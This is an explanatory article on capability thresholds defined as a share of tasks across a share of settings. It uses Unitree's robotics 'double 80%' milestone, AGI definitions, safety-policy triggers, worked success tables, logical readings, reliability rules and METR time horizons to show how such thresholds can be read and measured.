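# Capability Thresholds Defined as a Share of Tasks Across a Share of Settings

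## Definitions of the form X% of tasks in Y% of settings

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which people agree that an AI system or robot can do something. Many such thresholds are a score on one test. A joint coverage threshold instead requires the system to complete a minimum share of tasks in a minimum share of settings, meaning the places or contexts where people use it, such as a particular home, company or computer network. In the best-known example, from robotics, Wang Xingxing, founder and chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects robots to have their "ChatGPT moment" when they can follow spoken or written instructions to complete about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar environments. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually an AI system about as capable as people across most or all cognitive tasks) often rest on a looser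 version of the same idea. So do some of the rules AI developers use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

### The Unitree milestone

The phrase "ChatGPT moment" refers to late 2022, when OpenAI's chatbot set off the mass adoption of language models. Robots have not had such a moment yet, and Wang's explanation for this is also why his threshold includes settings. He told the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 that a model with enough data and training succeeds close to 100% of the time in a fixed scene, but that the rate drops steeply if the objects or surroundings change a little (edited transcript in 雷峰网, *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲*, 2026). If he is right, a buyer can infer very little from a near-perfect score in one familiar room about how the robot will perform in another.

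Wang's test originally consisted of a single task. At the same conference a year earlier, he told reporters that the "ChatGPT moment" would come when a humanoid robot could follow its owner's instructions to smoothly hand a bottle of water to one person sitting in a large group in an unfamiliar environment (Liu and Qiao, 2025, *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*).

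At the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai on 5 November 2025, Wang Xingxing offered what he called a simple, perhaps inaccurate, idea: in an unfamiliar everyday scene, a robot given speech or text can manage about 80% of tasks. A few sentences later, he imagined a robot in a place it had never seen, told to fetch a glass of water or take something to a journalist, with objects that were also new to it. He said an 80% *success rate* there would already be a breakthrough. 陈, 张 and colleagues (2025) quote the speech at length in *【“近”观进博】王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人“真的干活*.

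Reports of that speech differ on whether it included one percentage or two. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) gives one, as does the long quotation. The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2026) describes the target as 80% of tasks across 80% of unfamiliar scenes. An opinion column, 钛媒体's *具身智能，卡在哪*, also gives both percentages, attributing them to the news agency Xinhua's report of the speech. The direct quotation deserves the most weight, but it is not a full transcript, and Wang may have given the second percentage elsewhere in the talk.

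By December, Wang was certainly using two percentages. In a television interview he spoke of a "double 80%", which 纯钧 (2025) describes in *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来* as an 80% task success rate in 80% of unfamiliar environments, on voice commands alone. Wang added that a robot did not need to succeed 100% of the time. The following spring, Ning (2026), *China’s Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry ‘ChatGPT Moment’*, and CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) both used the now familiar wording, 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar scenarios or environments.

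In August 2026, some reports of Wang's threshold gave only one percentage. The Reuters text in RTHK's *Unitree boss says 'ChatGPT moment' closer for industry* (2026) quotes Wang hoping for a robot that enters "an unfamiliar household" and achieves about 80% of tasks. 高 (2026), in *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*, reports that he asked for about 80% of daily tasks in *any* unfamiliar environment, such as a home. However, the transcript in 雷峰网 contains both percentages, and The Asia Business Daily's *Unitree Chairman* (2026) includes both versions. This looks more like a difference in reporting than a change in Wang's view. On 22 October 2026, Wang again used two percentages, about 80% of the *main* tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar scenes, according to 财经网's *王兴兴谈具身智能GPT时刻挑战* (2026). The word "main" was new.

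His forecasts moved too. The right-hand column below simply adds each forecast to the date on which he made it.

| Date of statement | Forecast | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | one to five years | August 2026 to August 2030 |
| November 2025 | next year or the year after | 2026 or 2027 |
| December 2025 | one to two years | December 2026 to December 2027 |
| April 2026 | two to three years | April 2028 to April 2029 |
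| August 2026 | two to three years at best, five to ten at the slowest | August 2028 to August 2036 |
| October 2026 | possibly one to two years | October 2027 to October 2028 |

The August 2026 forecast drew attention because it came a day after Unitree's stock market debut. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compared it with the previous year's outer limit of five years. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reports that Wang shortened it again two months later, crediting OpenAI's GPT-6 and the expected GPT-7. The top row of the table is about delivering a water bottle, while the bottom row is about doing most of the housework in most homes. A robot could do the first years before the second, so both forecasts could be right, and the difference between them need not mean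 that Wang changed his mind.

Another Chinese founder, Wang He of the robotics company Galbot, gives a similar figure. He expects the breakthrough by 2028 and, according to RTHK, defines it as robots performing about 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without specialised training. Cheng (2026) gives a fuller version in *Is the frontier of humanoid robotics shifting from hardware to intelligence?*, in which the robot must achieve success rates of 70% to 80% on common skills that people pick up without special training and that it has never specifically learned. Ordinary users must also be able to retrain it cheaply for their own surroundings. The Next Web questioned whether two founders naming the same percentage band showed an engineering consensus or an industry talking point. The founders agree less than their figures suggest, because Wang He specifies no share of settings and lets users retrain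 the robot for a particular place, whereas Wang Xingxing wants it to cope on arrival.

### Tasks, settings and the success table

A *task* is a piece of work with a stated goal, such as loading a dishwasher. A *case* is one task attempted in one setting. A *success table* has settings as rows and tasks as columns, and each entry records whether the system succeeds in that case. The invented example below is for a robot that tries five chores in five homes it has never seen.

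| | Fetch water | Load dishwasher | Fold towels | Make bed | Tidy room | Coverage of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 80% |
| Home B | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 80% |
| Home C | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 80% |
| Home D | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 80% |
| Home E | yes | no | no | no | no | 20% |
| Coverage of homes | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | |

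*Coverage* is the share of tasks that the system can do in a given setting, or the share of settings in which it can do a given task. The table's right-hand column and bottom row show these two kinds of coverage. Every coverage figure also needs a *population*, which is the full set of tasks or settings being counted and their weights. In the table, the population is five homes and five chores, all weighted equally. In Wang's sentence, it is "unfamiliar environments" and "tasks", but nobody has listed which environments or tasks these include.

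Wang's successive wordings cover different amounts of such a table. The August 2025 wording, about a water bottle, covers a single entry. The version with one percentage covers a row, and whether the invented robot passes depends on which row. If "an unfamiliar household" means a typical one, the robot passes, since it manages 80% of the chores in four homes out of five. If the condition is *any* unfamiliar environment, as in 高's report, the robot fails because of Home E. The requirement is then 80% of tasks in 100% of settings, so the version with one percentage can be harder to meet than the version with two, even though it sounds more modest.

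In the August 2026 speech, Wang described a Unitree robot that tidies a meeting room, with one model switching between seven or eight tasks. According to 雷峰网, the company had collected the data and done the training mainly in one meeting room. However well the robot does there, the result covers only one familiar setting, far short of the range of settings that the definition requires.

### AGI definitions, safety policies and the difference between milestones and triggers

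Definitions of AGI tend to express the share in words rather than numbers. *AGI*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, collects several. A common one requires human-level ability across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks", and OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Both include a share of tasks but no separate share of settings. A 1997 definition comes closer to including one, since it requires systems to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Like "80%", "most" and "vast majority" depend on which tasks are being counted, but they are also less precise because they give no number.

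In AI safety, the form appears in *frontier safety policies*, the published rules in which developers state which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. A tester can't directly observe a worry such as "the model could carry out cyberattacks on its own", so the developer has to turn it into tasks and a passing mark, as Anthropic did with a rule set at 50%. Settings matter here, as they do for a household robot, because an attack that works on one company's network may fail on another's.

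These policies use a threshold as a *trigger*, meaning that crossing it is meant to set off an action, such as stronger security or a delay to a release. Wang's 80%, by contrast, is a milestone to announce. He calls it a tipping point that would bring explosive growth for the industry, and investors may well care when it comes, but reaching it wouldn't require anyone to act. The Next Web observed that Unitree had published no target date for the household robot, and that Wang did not say what the company would do differently if the slower forecast proved right.

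Who gains from a generous interpretation depends on whether the threshold is a milestone or a trigger. A company gains from declaring a milestone early, so outsiders should check for easy tasks and friendly settings. Crossing a trigger requires safeguards, which gives a developer some reason to find that its model falls short. It may be tempted to choose hard tasks, mark strictly and make only half-hearted attempts to bring out the model's abilities. Vague wording does little harm in a milestone beyond disputes over who was first, but in a trigger it lets whoever interprets it decide whether the safeguards are applied.

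A trigger for safeguards may also need a different number from a milestone. A household robot that succeeds at 80% of chores could still be worth having. For a dangerous capability, 80% could be far too late, since an attacker who can try many networks may need to break into only one. The form allows a lower trigger, but a figure that suits an announcement may not suit a safeguard. A milestone also becomes a trigger once a contract or law attaches a consequence to it, even though nobody chose its wording for that purpose.

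### What the bare sentence leaves open

The column in 钛媒体 advises readers who hear of a robotics breakthrough to ask how many scenes it covered, which tasks it included, and how the testers counted failures. These are good questions to build on, and anyone checking "80% of tasks in 80% of settings" would have to decide on at least the following.

- *The reading.* One tester might look for homes in which the robot does at least 80% of the chores. Another might look for chores that it does in at least 80% of the homes. Both are fair paraphrases of the sentence. In the invented table four homes out of five pass, so the robot has crossed the threshold on the homes-first count, but only one chore out of five passes, so on the other count it is nowhere near.

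- *The success rule.* A "yes" might stand for one success in one attempt, or for success nearly every time. Wang slid between a share of tasks and a success rate within a single speech, and the two describe different machines. One robot always manages four chores and never the fifth. Another fumbles every chore one time in five. Both score 80%, but only the first has an owner who knows what to leave to it. The tester also needs a view on half-tidied rooms, time limits and human help.

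- *The tasks.* "Tasks", "daily tasks" and "main tasks" have all appeared in reports of Wang's milestone, and the last would let a company set aside awkward chores as minor. Splitting matters too. If the list counted fetching tea and fetching a book as separate tasks, and the robot managed both everywhere, its coverage in Home E would rise from 20% to 43% with no gain in skill beyond fetching.

- *The settings.* A home can be unfamiliar because the robot has never entered it, though its layout and furniture closely match those in the training data. It can also be unfamiliar in every respect. Someone has to choose the homes, and in existing tests of robots in new homes that someone may be the manufacturer: the American company Figure recruited the households and picked the chores for its own 2026 test, as 钛媒体 notes.

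- *The aggregation rule*, which turns many results into one number or one verdict. Instead of applying two bars, a tester could throw all 25 cases together and count 17 successes, a *pooled rate* of 68%. Pooling lets the good homes make up for the bad one. A rule that looked at the worst home would report 20%.

- *The sample.* No one can test every home, and a few homes prove little. Suppose the robot would in truth reach the 80% mark in only 60% of all homes. If a tester picked five at random, the chance that at least four of them would pass is still about 34%, so roughly one such test in three would announce a threshold that the robot had not reached.

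## The order of the two percentages

A tester can check "80% of tasks in 80% of settings" home by home or chore by chore. The hypothetical robot in the five-home table passed one way and failed the other. The phrase could also mean that the robot can do the same 80% of chores in each of 80% of homes, or that a certain share of all attempts succeed. The choice matters because a robot with an overall success rate of 64% can pass while one with a rate above 95% can fail.

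### Four readings of the sentence

Let M(s, t) be 1 if the system succeeds at task t in setting s, and 0 if it fails. Let c(s) be the share of tasks it succeeds at in setting s (a row of the success table), and let d(t) be the share of settings in which it succeeds at task t (a column). X is the required share of tasks and Y is the required share of settings, both 80% here.

- *Settings-first.* In at least Y of the settings, the system can do at least X of the tasks. In symbols, c(s) ≥ X for at least a share Y of all settings s. The tasks may differ from setting to setting.
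- *Tasks-first.* At least X of the tasks each work in at least Y of the settings. In symbols, d(t) ≥ Y for at least a share X of all tasks t. The settings may differ from task to task.
- *Fixed-set.* There is one set A containing at least Y of the settings, and one set B containing at least X of the tasks, such that every task in B works in every setting in A. In symbols, M(s, t) = 1 for all s in A and t in B.
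- *Pooled rate.* The average of M(s, t) over all cases is at least some bar p. The sentence doesn't supply p. Multiplying the two percentages gives 64%, though someone who remembers only "80%" would probably use that.

The fixed-set reading implies both ordered readings. In each home in A, the robot can do every chore in B, which contains at least 80% of the chores, so that home passes. Since A contains at least 80% of the homes, the robot passes under the settings-first reading. Swapping homes and chores in the argument shows that it also passes under the tasks-first reading.

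These patterns also occur in ordinary sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* gives a formal counterpart for each. The two orders are the two readings of "Most films were reviewed by two critics", which can mean that most films each had two reviewers, or that there are two critics who each reviewed most films. The fixed-set pattern, which logicians call *branching*, appears in the claim that most boys in one class and most girls in another "have all dated each other". The pooled pattern counts pairs, so the claim that people are usually grateful to firemen who rescue them is true if the rescued person is grateful in most pairs of rescuer and rescued.

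It isn't obvious which of these readings people hear. *Generalized quantifiers in Dependence Logic* (2011) treats the fixed-set reading as a natural one for a sentence saying that most dots and most stars "are all connected by lines". Gierasimczuk and Szymanik (2008), in *Interpreting Quantifier Combinations*, tested similar sentences on 90 philosophy students in Warsaw and 32 computer science students at Stanford. The students saw nine pictures of squares and circles, each with a sentence such as "More than 3 circles and more than 2 squares are connected by lines". In seven of the pictures the sentence was true in both orders but not for any fixed set, and in the other two it was false on every reading. The weaker, both-orders reading fitted 93% of the answers in Warsaw and 96% at Stanford.

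That experiment looked for the weakest meaning people would accept, so it doesn't show that they reject the fixed-set reading. Its sentences also used counts instead of percentages and joined two groups with "and". In a separate test, most students judged that such a sentence keeps its meaning when the two groups change places. This result is more worrying for anyone who publishes a joint threshold, because readers may treat "80% of tasks in 80% of settings" the same way and assume that the order makes no difference.

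### A robot that passes in only one order

The hypothetical robot from the five-home table could do only one chore in Home E, fetching water. Suppose it now fails at that too.

| | Fetch water | Load dishwasher | Fold towels | Make bed | Tidy room | Coverage of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 80% |
| Home B | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 80% |
| Home C | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 80% |
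| Home D | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 80% |
| Home E | no | no | no | no | no | 0% |
| Coverage of homes | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | |

The robot can do 80% of the chores in four of the five homes, so it passes on the settings-first reading. It fails on the tasks-first reading, which requires it to do four of the five chores in 80% of the homes, because only fetching water meets that mark. It also fails on the fixed-set reading, because fetching water is the only chore it can do in all of Homes A to D. Its pooled success rate is 16 out of 25, or 64%.

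The gap can be wider still. Suppose a robot is tested on ten chores in ten homes. It fails at every chore in two homes and at two chores in each of the other eight. Those eight homes pass, so settings-first is satisfied. But the sixteen failures in those eight homes can be spread so that every chore fails in at least one of them. Each chore then works in at most seven of the ten homes, so none reaches 80%.

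The number of successes doesn't determine the verdicts either. Three of the patterns below have 16 successes in a table of five homes and five chores, but each gets a different set of verdicts.

| Pattern | Pooled rate | Homes with at least 80% of chores | Chores that work in at least 80% of homes | Fixed set of four homes and four chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing works in one home; each other home fails on a different chore | 64% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | no |
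| One chore works nowhere; each other chore fails in a different home | 64% | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | no |
| The same four chores work in the same four homes, and nothing else works | 64% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | yes |
| Every home fails on a different chore | 80% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | no |

The bottom row shows that passing in both orders is a weaker condition than having a fixed set. Every home and every chore reaches 80%, yet any four homes have only one working chore in common. An owner would find the robot useful, but a manufacturer couldn't print a list of four chores on the box that all work in the same four homes out of five.

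A fixed set is also harder to test for. For either order, a tester adds up the rows or columns once. To find a fixed set, the tester may have to try different groups of homes. The number of possible groups grows quickly, from 45 groups of eight among ten homes to about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of eighty among a hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that checking the branching version of "most" is intractable in general, whereas the ordered and pooled versions stay manageable. Gierasimczuk and Szymanik suggest that this difficulty is one reason people settle for the weaker meaning.

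### How much an average reveals

Companies often publish only an average. Two short calculations show how little it says about an 80/80 threshold.

The lowest pooled rate a robot can have and still pass settings-first at 80/80 is X × Y = 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A robot has this rate if it does exactly 80% of the chores in exactly 80% of the homes and none in the others.

Now take a robot that fails, and make its average as high as possible. It fails because fewer than 80% of homes reach the bar. The best it can do is to be perfect in the homes that pass and to fall just short of 80% in the others, which brings its average close to

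Y + (1 − Y) × X = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%.

A failing robot's pooled rate can come close to 96% but can't reach it, so a pooled rate of 96% or more guarantees a pass. This bound equals 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y), which doesn't change if X and Y are swapped. Both bounds therefore hold for the tasks-first reading too.

Suppose a threshold requires a robot to do at least 80% of the chores in at least 80% of homes. A robot that does 100% of the chores in 79 homes out of 100 and 79% in the other 21 averages 95.6%, but fails because only 79 homes reach 80%. A robot that does 80% of the chores in 80 homes and none in the other 20 averages 64%, but passes. Most buyers would prefer the robot that failed. Hard cut-offs in general cause this problem, because a home at 79% counts the same as a home at zero, but using two cut-offs makes it worse.

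A pooled rate between 64% and 96% is therefore not enough to determine whether a robot passes the 80/80 threshold. Stricter thresholds narrow this range. For 95% of tasks in 95% of settings, it runs from about 90% to 99.75%. The bounds also allow conversion between the two orders. A robot that does 98% of tasks in 98% of settings has a pooled rate of at least 96.04%, enough to guarantee an 80/80 pass tasks-first.

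If a table is large enough, it can lack a fixed set at any average success rate below 100%. For example, a robot tested on 100 chores in each of 100 homes might fail only 41 times, each in a different home and on a different chore, for a pooled success rate of 99.6%. The tester may leave out 20 homes and 20 chores, but each omission removes at most one failure. At least one failure always remains, so the robot does not meet the threshold. The fixed-set reading probably needs to allow a few failures inside the set.

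Real results can fall on either side of the lower bound. ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HomeLoop*, built a simulated benchmark of 20 household tasks in which an AI model controls a robot and the home's networked devices. They ran one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, in ten further homes, and it passed 73 of the 174 combinations of home and task that they tested, or 42%. A full table would have 200 entries. Even if Gemma had succeeded in all 26 missing ones, its pooled rate would be 49.5%, still below 64%, so it fails in both orders however the successes are arranged. (Gemma wasn't the best of the six models in the benchmark's main house, but it was the only one they tried in the others.)

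*WorldEdge* (2026), which tests robots on sequences of tasks in virtual houses, reports a pooled success rate of 80.3% for one evaluation (143 of 178 tasks). This rate is well inside the range where an average can't show whether the threshold is met, even though it is close to the threshold percentage. The paper also reports the mean number of successes per house and the share of houses in which the robot succeeds at every eligible task among the first five. The share of houses is a settings-first measure with X set at 100%, and it can't be calculated from the pooled rate.

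### Averages, worst cases and learning theory

Machine-learning researchers faced a similar choice when they asked how a model should perform in places that its training data didn't cover. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) sets out three answers. Each place is called a *domain*, which might be a hospital for a medical imaging model or a camera trap for a model that identifies wildlife. A model's *risk* in a domain is its expected loss there, which can be its error rate.

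One goal is to minimise the average risk over domains, but a model with a good average can still do badly in a large group of them. Another is to minimise the risk in the worst domain. This protects everyone, but it tends to produce over-cautious models because the worst case may be very unlikely. It is also impossible to achieve without some limit on how much domains can differ. For example, some home will always have a staircase that a household robot can't climb or a cupboard it can't reach.

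Their own proposal is to require good performance with high probability. A model generalises with risk t at level α if

Pr(risk in domain e ≤ t) ≥ α,

where e is a domain drawn at random. Put settings in place of domains, let the risk be the share of tasks that fail, and set t = 20% and α = 80%. The result is exactly the settings-first reading. Eastwood and colleagues fix α and then try to make t as small as they can, whereas a capability threshold fixes both numbers and asks for a yes or no. Setting α to 100% brings back the worst case, and setting it to 50% gives the median domain. A 2025 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), uses the same definition, again because no model can generalise to every possible domain.

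Gemma's results in the ten homes show how far these measures can differ for one system. Its pooled average was 42%, but in its worst home it passed 4 of 17 tasks, or 24%. For the settings-first version, with the share of homes fixed at 80%, the highest task share Gemma met in eight of the ten homes was 37% of the tested tasks. "37% of tasks in 80% of homes" is arguably more useful than a pass or fail verdict because it shows how far the system is from the target.

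The "probably approximately correct" guarantee of learning theory, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, also has two nested tolerances, so people can easily confuse it with a joint threshold. A learning method sees a random sample of examples and produces a rule for classifying new ones. The guarantee is

Pr(error of the rule ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is the error it tolerates and δ is the chance of doing worse than that. With both at 20%, the guarantee looks just like 80/80. But the outer probability here is about luck in the training sample. It means that at least 80% of training runs would produce a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. In a settings-first threshold, training is over, and the outer percentage covers the places where one finished robot has to work.

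The difference matters in practice because a developer who gets an unlucky training sample can collect another or a larger one, but the owner of Home E can't exchange the home. Learning theory also requires a method that can meet any choice of ε and δ, given enough examples, and usually assumes that the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Wang's threshold fixes both percentages and is meant for rooms that differ from the training room.

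### Choosing a reading for a purpose

Settings-first is the natural reading for someone buying one robot, because their home is one row of the table. If that home resembles a random draw from the homes that the percentage covers, a pass means at least a four in five chance that the robot will do most of the chores there. A pass doesn't show which chores those are. Someone who mainly needs help with the dishwasher would learn more from the dishwasher column, which shows 60% in the worked table.

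The buyer also learns nothing about the other 20% of homes, where the robot may do almost 80% of the chores or none of them. A return policy would help, as would a minimum for every home. If the robot had to do at least 50% of the chores in every home, an 80/80 pass would guarantee a pooled rate of 74% instead of 64%.

A company developing one product feature, such as opening doors, can decide whether to release it by checking that it works in enough homes, without knowing how well the robot folds towels. In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model for each of five skills and gave each model ten trials in each of five new environments. If eight successes out of ten count as working, then opening drawers and standing up fallen objects worked in all five environments, and opening doors, picking up bags and picking up tissues worked in four. Every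 skill therefore meets the tasks-first bar. The settings-first bar cannot be applied, because each skill had its own set of environments and no single environment hosted all five skills.

Results by task can also help a developer decide what to release and what to fix. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) gives success rates for simulated robot tasks across object layouts that the developers kept hidden. Of the ten tasks in its "generalization" group, none reached 80% before a round of improvement and three did afterwards: pouring liquid, stacking bowls and arranging the largest number. Sorting nesting dolls reached 78.9%, while storing a laptop and headphones stayed at zero. An average for the group would have hidden the difference between the skills that were almost ready and the one that didn't work at all.

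Tasks-first works poorly when a customer buys all the features together in one robot. Suppose five features each work in 80% of homes, and their failures are independent. All five work in only 33% of homes, and at least four work in about 74%, so the bundle narrowly misses 80/80 settings-first even though every feature passed. If the five features instead fail in the same homes, all of them work in 80% of homes and none work in the rest. The company needs the full table to distinguish these cases.

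For a regulator, the best reading depends on whether a pass grants permission or triggers a restriction. When a regulator approves a robot for care homes, the fixed-set reading is appealing because staff could have a written list of tasks and a description of suitable homes, and inspectors could check one against the other. However, a strict version would reject the robot with 41 failures in 10,000 cases. A workable rule might require the robot to succeed at each listed task in, say, 95% of the listed homes.

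The same reading would be a poor trigger for safeguards against a dangerous capability. A fixed set implies a pass in both orders, so a trigger based on it could never go off before the others and might go off much later. A settings-first trigger can also miss a danger. With company networks in place of homes and attack techniques in place of chores, four techniques might each work on four networks out of five, each failing on a different one, while a fifth works nowhere. Only one network in five would reach the 80% bar, so the trigger would not go off, although an attacker with any one of the four techniques could get into most of the networks. A cautious regulator would act on a pass in either order. It might also watch the pooled rate, which is the best guide to total harm when many attackers try many techniques on many targets and each success does about the same damage.

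## Success on one task in one setting

Each "yes" or "no" in a success table depends on how reliably the system must succeed. A threshold such as "80% of tasks in 80% of settings" therefore needs a third number, the required success rate, which usually goes unstated. Suppose a robot succeeds 70% of the time at every chore in every home. It can do every chore in every home if it has to succeed more than half the time, but no chore in any home if it has to succeed at least 80% of the time.

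Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds in a given case, and let r be the required reliability. The entry in the table is "yes" if p ≥ r. A tester can't observe p directly, so they must run k tries and apply a rule to the results.

### One success in k tries, most tries or every try

The most lenient rule accepts a case if at least one of the k tries works. If the tries are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of passing is

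1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a system passes when at least one of ten independent tries works, a 10% chance of success per try gives it a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of passing. A 6.7% chance per try is enough to pass half the time. The strictest rule requires every try to work, which has probability p^k for k tries with a chance p of success on each. Under that rule, a system making ten tries needs a 93.3% chance per try to pass half the time.

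| Chance of success per try | At least one success in ten | At least six in ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 97% | 11% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 99.8% | 35% |
| 93.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |

One success is enough when failures have minor consequences and someone can tell which try worked. A programmer with good automatic tests can run ten attempts and keep one that passes. An attacker may be able to do the same, so one success in ten tries is a sensible trigger for safeguards, and Anthropic has used such a rule in its safety policy. For a robot handing out medicine, even requiring ten successes in ten tries may be too weak, since a robot that gives the wrong pill one time in ten would still pass about a third of the time.

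The formula assumes that tries are independent, but a model often fails the same task repeatedly for the same reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If one success is enough to pass a task, GPT-5 passes about two thirds of these tasks. If it must succeed on every try, it passes about one third. If every try had been an independent coin flip, six tries would have produced at least one success on 98% of the tasks and six successes on under 2%. The gap between the two rules was therefore much smaller than the formula predicts, but the share of tasks passed was still about twice as high under the one-success rule.

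### Chains of tasks

People often want several tasks done in a row. To clean up after dinner, a robot might have to clear the table, scrape the plates, load the dishwasher, wash the pans and wipe the counter. If it succeeds at each task 80% of the time and the failures are independent, it completes all five 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. To finish the whole job on 80% of evenings, it would need to succeed at each task about 95.6% of the time.

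As with the features, the figure rises to 80% if all the failures fall on the same evenings. If no two failures ever fell on the same evening, the five failure rates of 20% would add up to 100%, and the robot would never finish.

If the robot notices each failure and can retry the task once, its chance of success on each task rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and its chance of completing the chain rises to 82%. Retrying works only for failures the robot can undo, such as dropping a towel, and not for those it can't, such as breaking a wine glass.

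### METR's time horizon

Unlike most headline measures of AI ability, METR's *time horizon* has a stated reliability level. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is likely to complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, since the model is usually several times faster than the expert on the tasks it completes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% version, and METR now publishes an 80% version too.

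To calculate a horizon, METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, most of which involve software, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable human time, it relies on an estimate. A model then tries each task several times, and each try either passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

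chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Setting the chance to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, and a flatter curve widens the gap.

The gap is large in practice. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures from METR's report quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its analysis implies a little over one hour at 80%. Going by the 50% figure, Opus 4.6 might take over a long day's work, though by the 80% figure it would need checking every hour or so.

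By November 2026, METR had added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the reliability level for the one-week figure. If the 80% horizon grows at the same pace, Opus 4.6's roughly elevenfold gap amounts to about a year of progress. Two people who agree on every test result could then date a "one-week" milestone about a year apart because they require different levels of reliability.

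The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain, partly because it depends on the shape of the curve. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. This reduced the gap to about fourfold. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the 50% horizon. There is also little data on long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the twelve-hour estimate.

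Steps along the scale also differ in how much improvement they require. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model's 80% horizon falls between about 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in reliability could lengthen it considerably.

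METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending Opus 4.6's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 10 to 20 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable because the curve fits short tasks poorly. Many jobs people would like to hand over need reliability closer to 99% than to 50%, and the best-known measure can't yet show how long a task models can complete that reliably.

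### Partial credit and the choice of grader

Time horizons count each try as a pass or a fail. Many other tests give partial credit, and their percentages are easily mistaken for success rates. The research group Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results on the criteria it applies to employees. The best models in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Someone who mistook the 65% for a pooled success rate would place the models just above the 64% minimum for an 80/80 pass, even though their success table would contain no "yes".

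Partial credit is still useful because it shows progress that pass-or-fail scores would hide, and a draft that meets two thirds of the criteria may save an employee some time. But the missing third may contain the hard part. Hong, Burnham and Bye found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

Epoch also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that work, so its practical standard for handing over a task was success on most tries. The results include no passes partly because Epoch removed a task that a model could do.

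Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in Epoch's next round, in November 2026, including the two that top Epoch's capabilities index. The verdict depends on the standard, because a model can lead an index by beating its rivals and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

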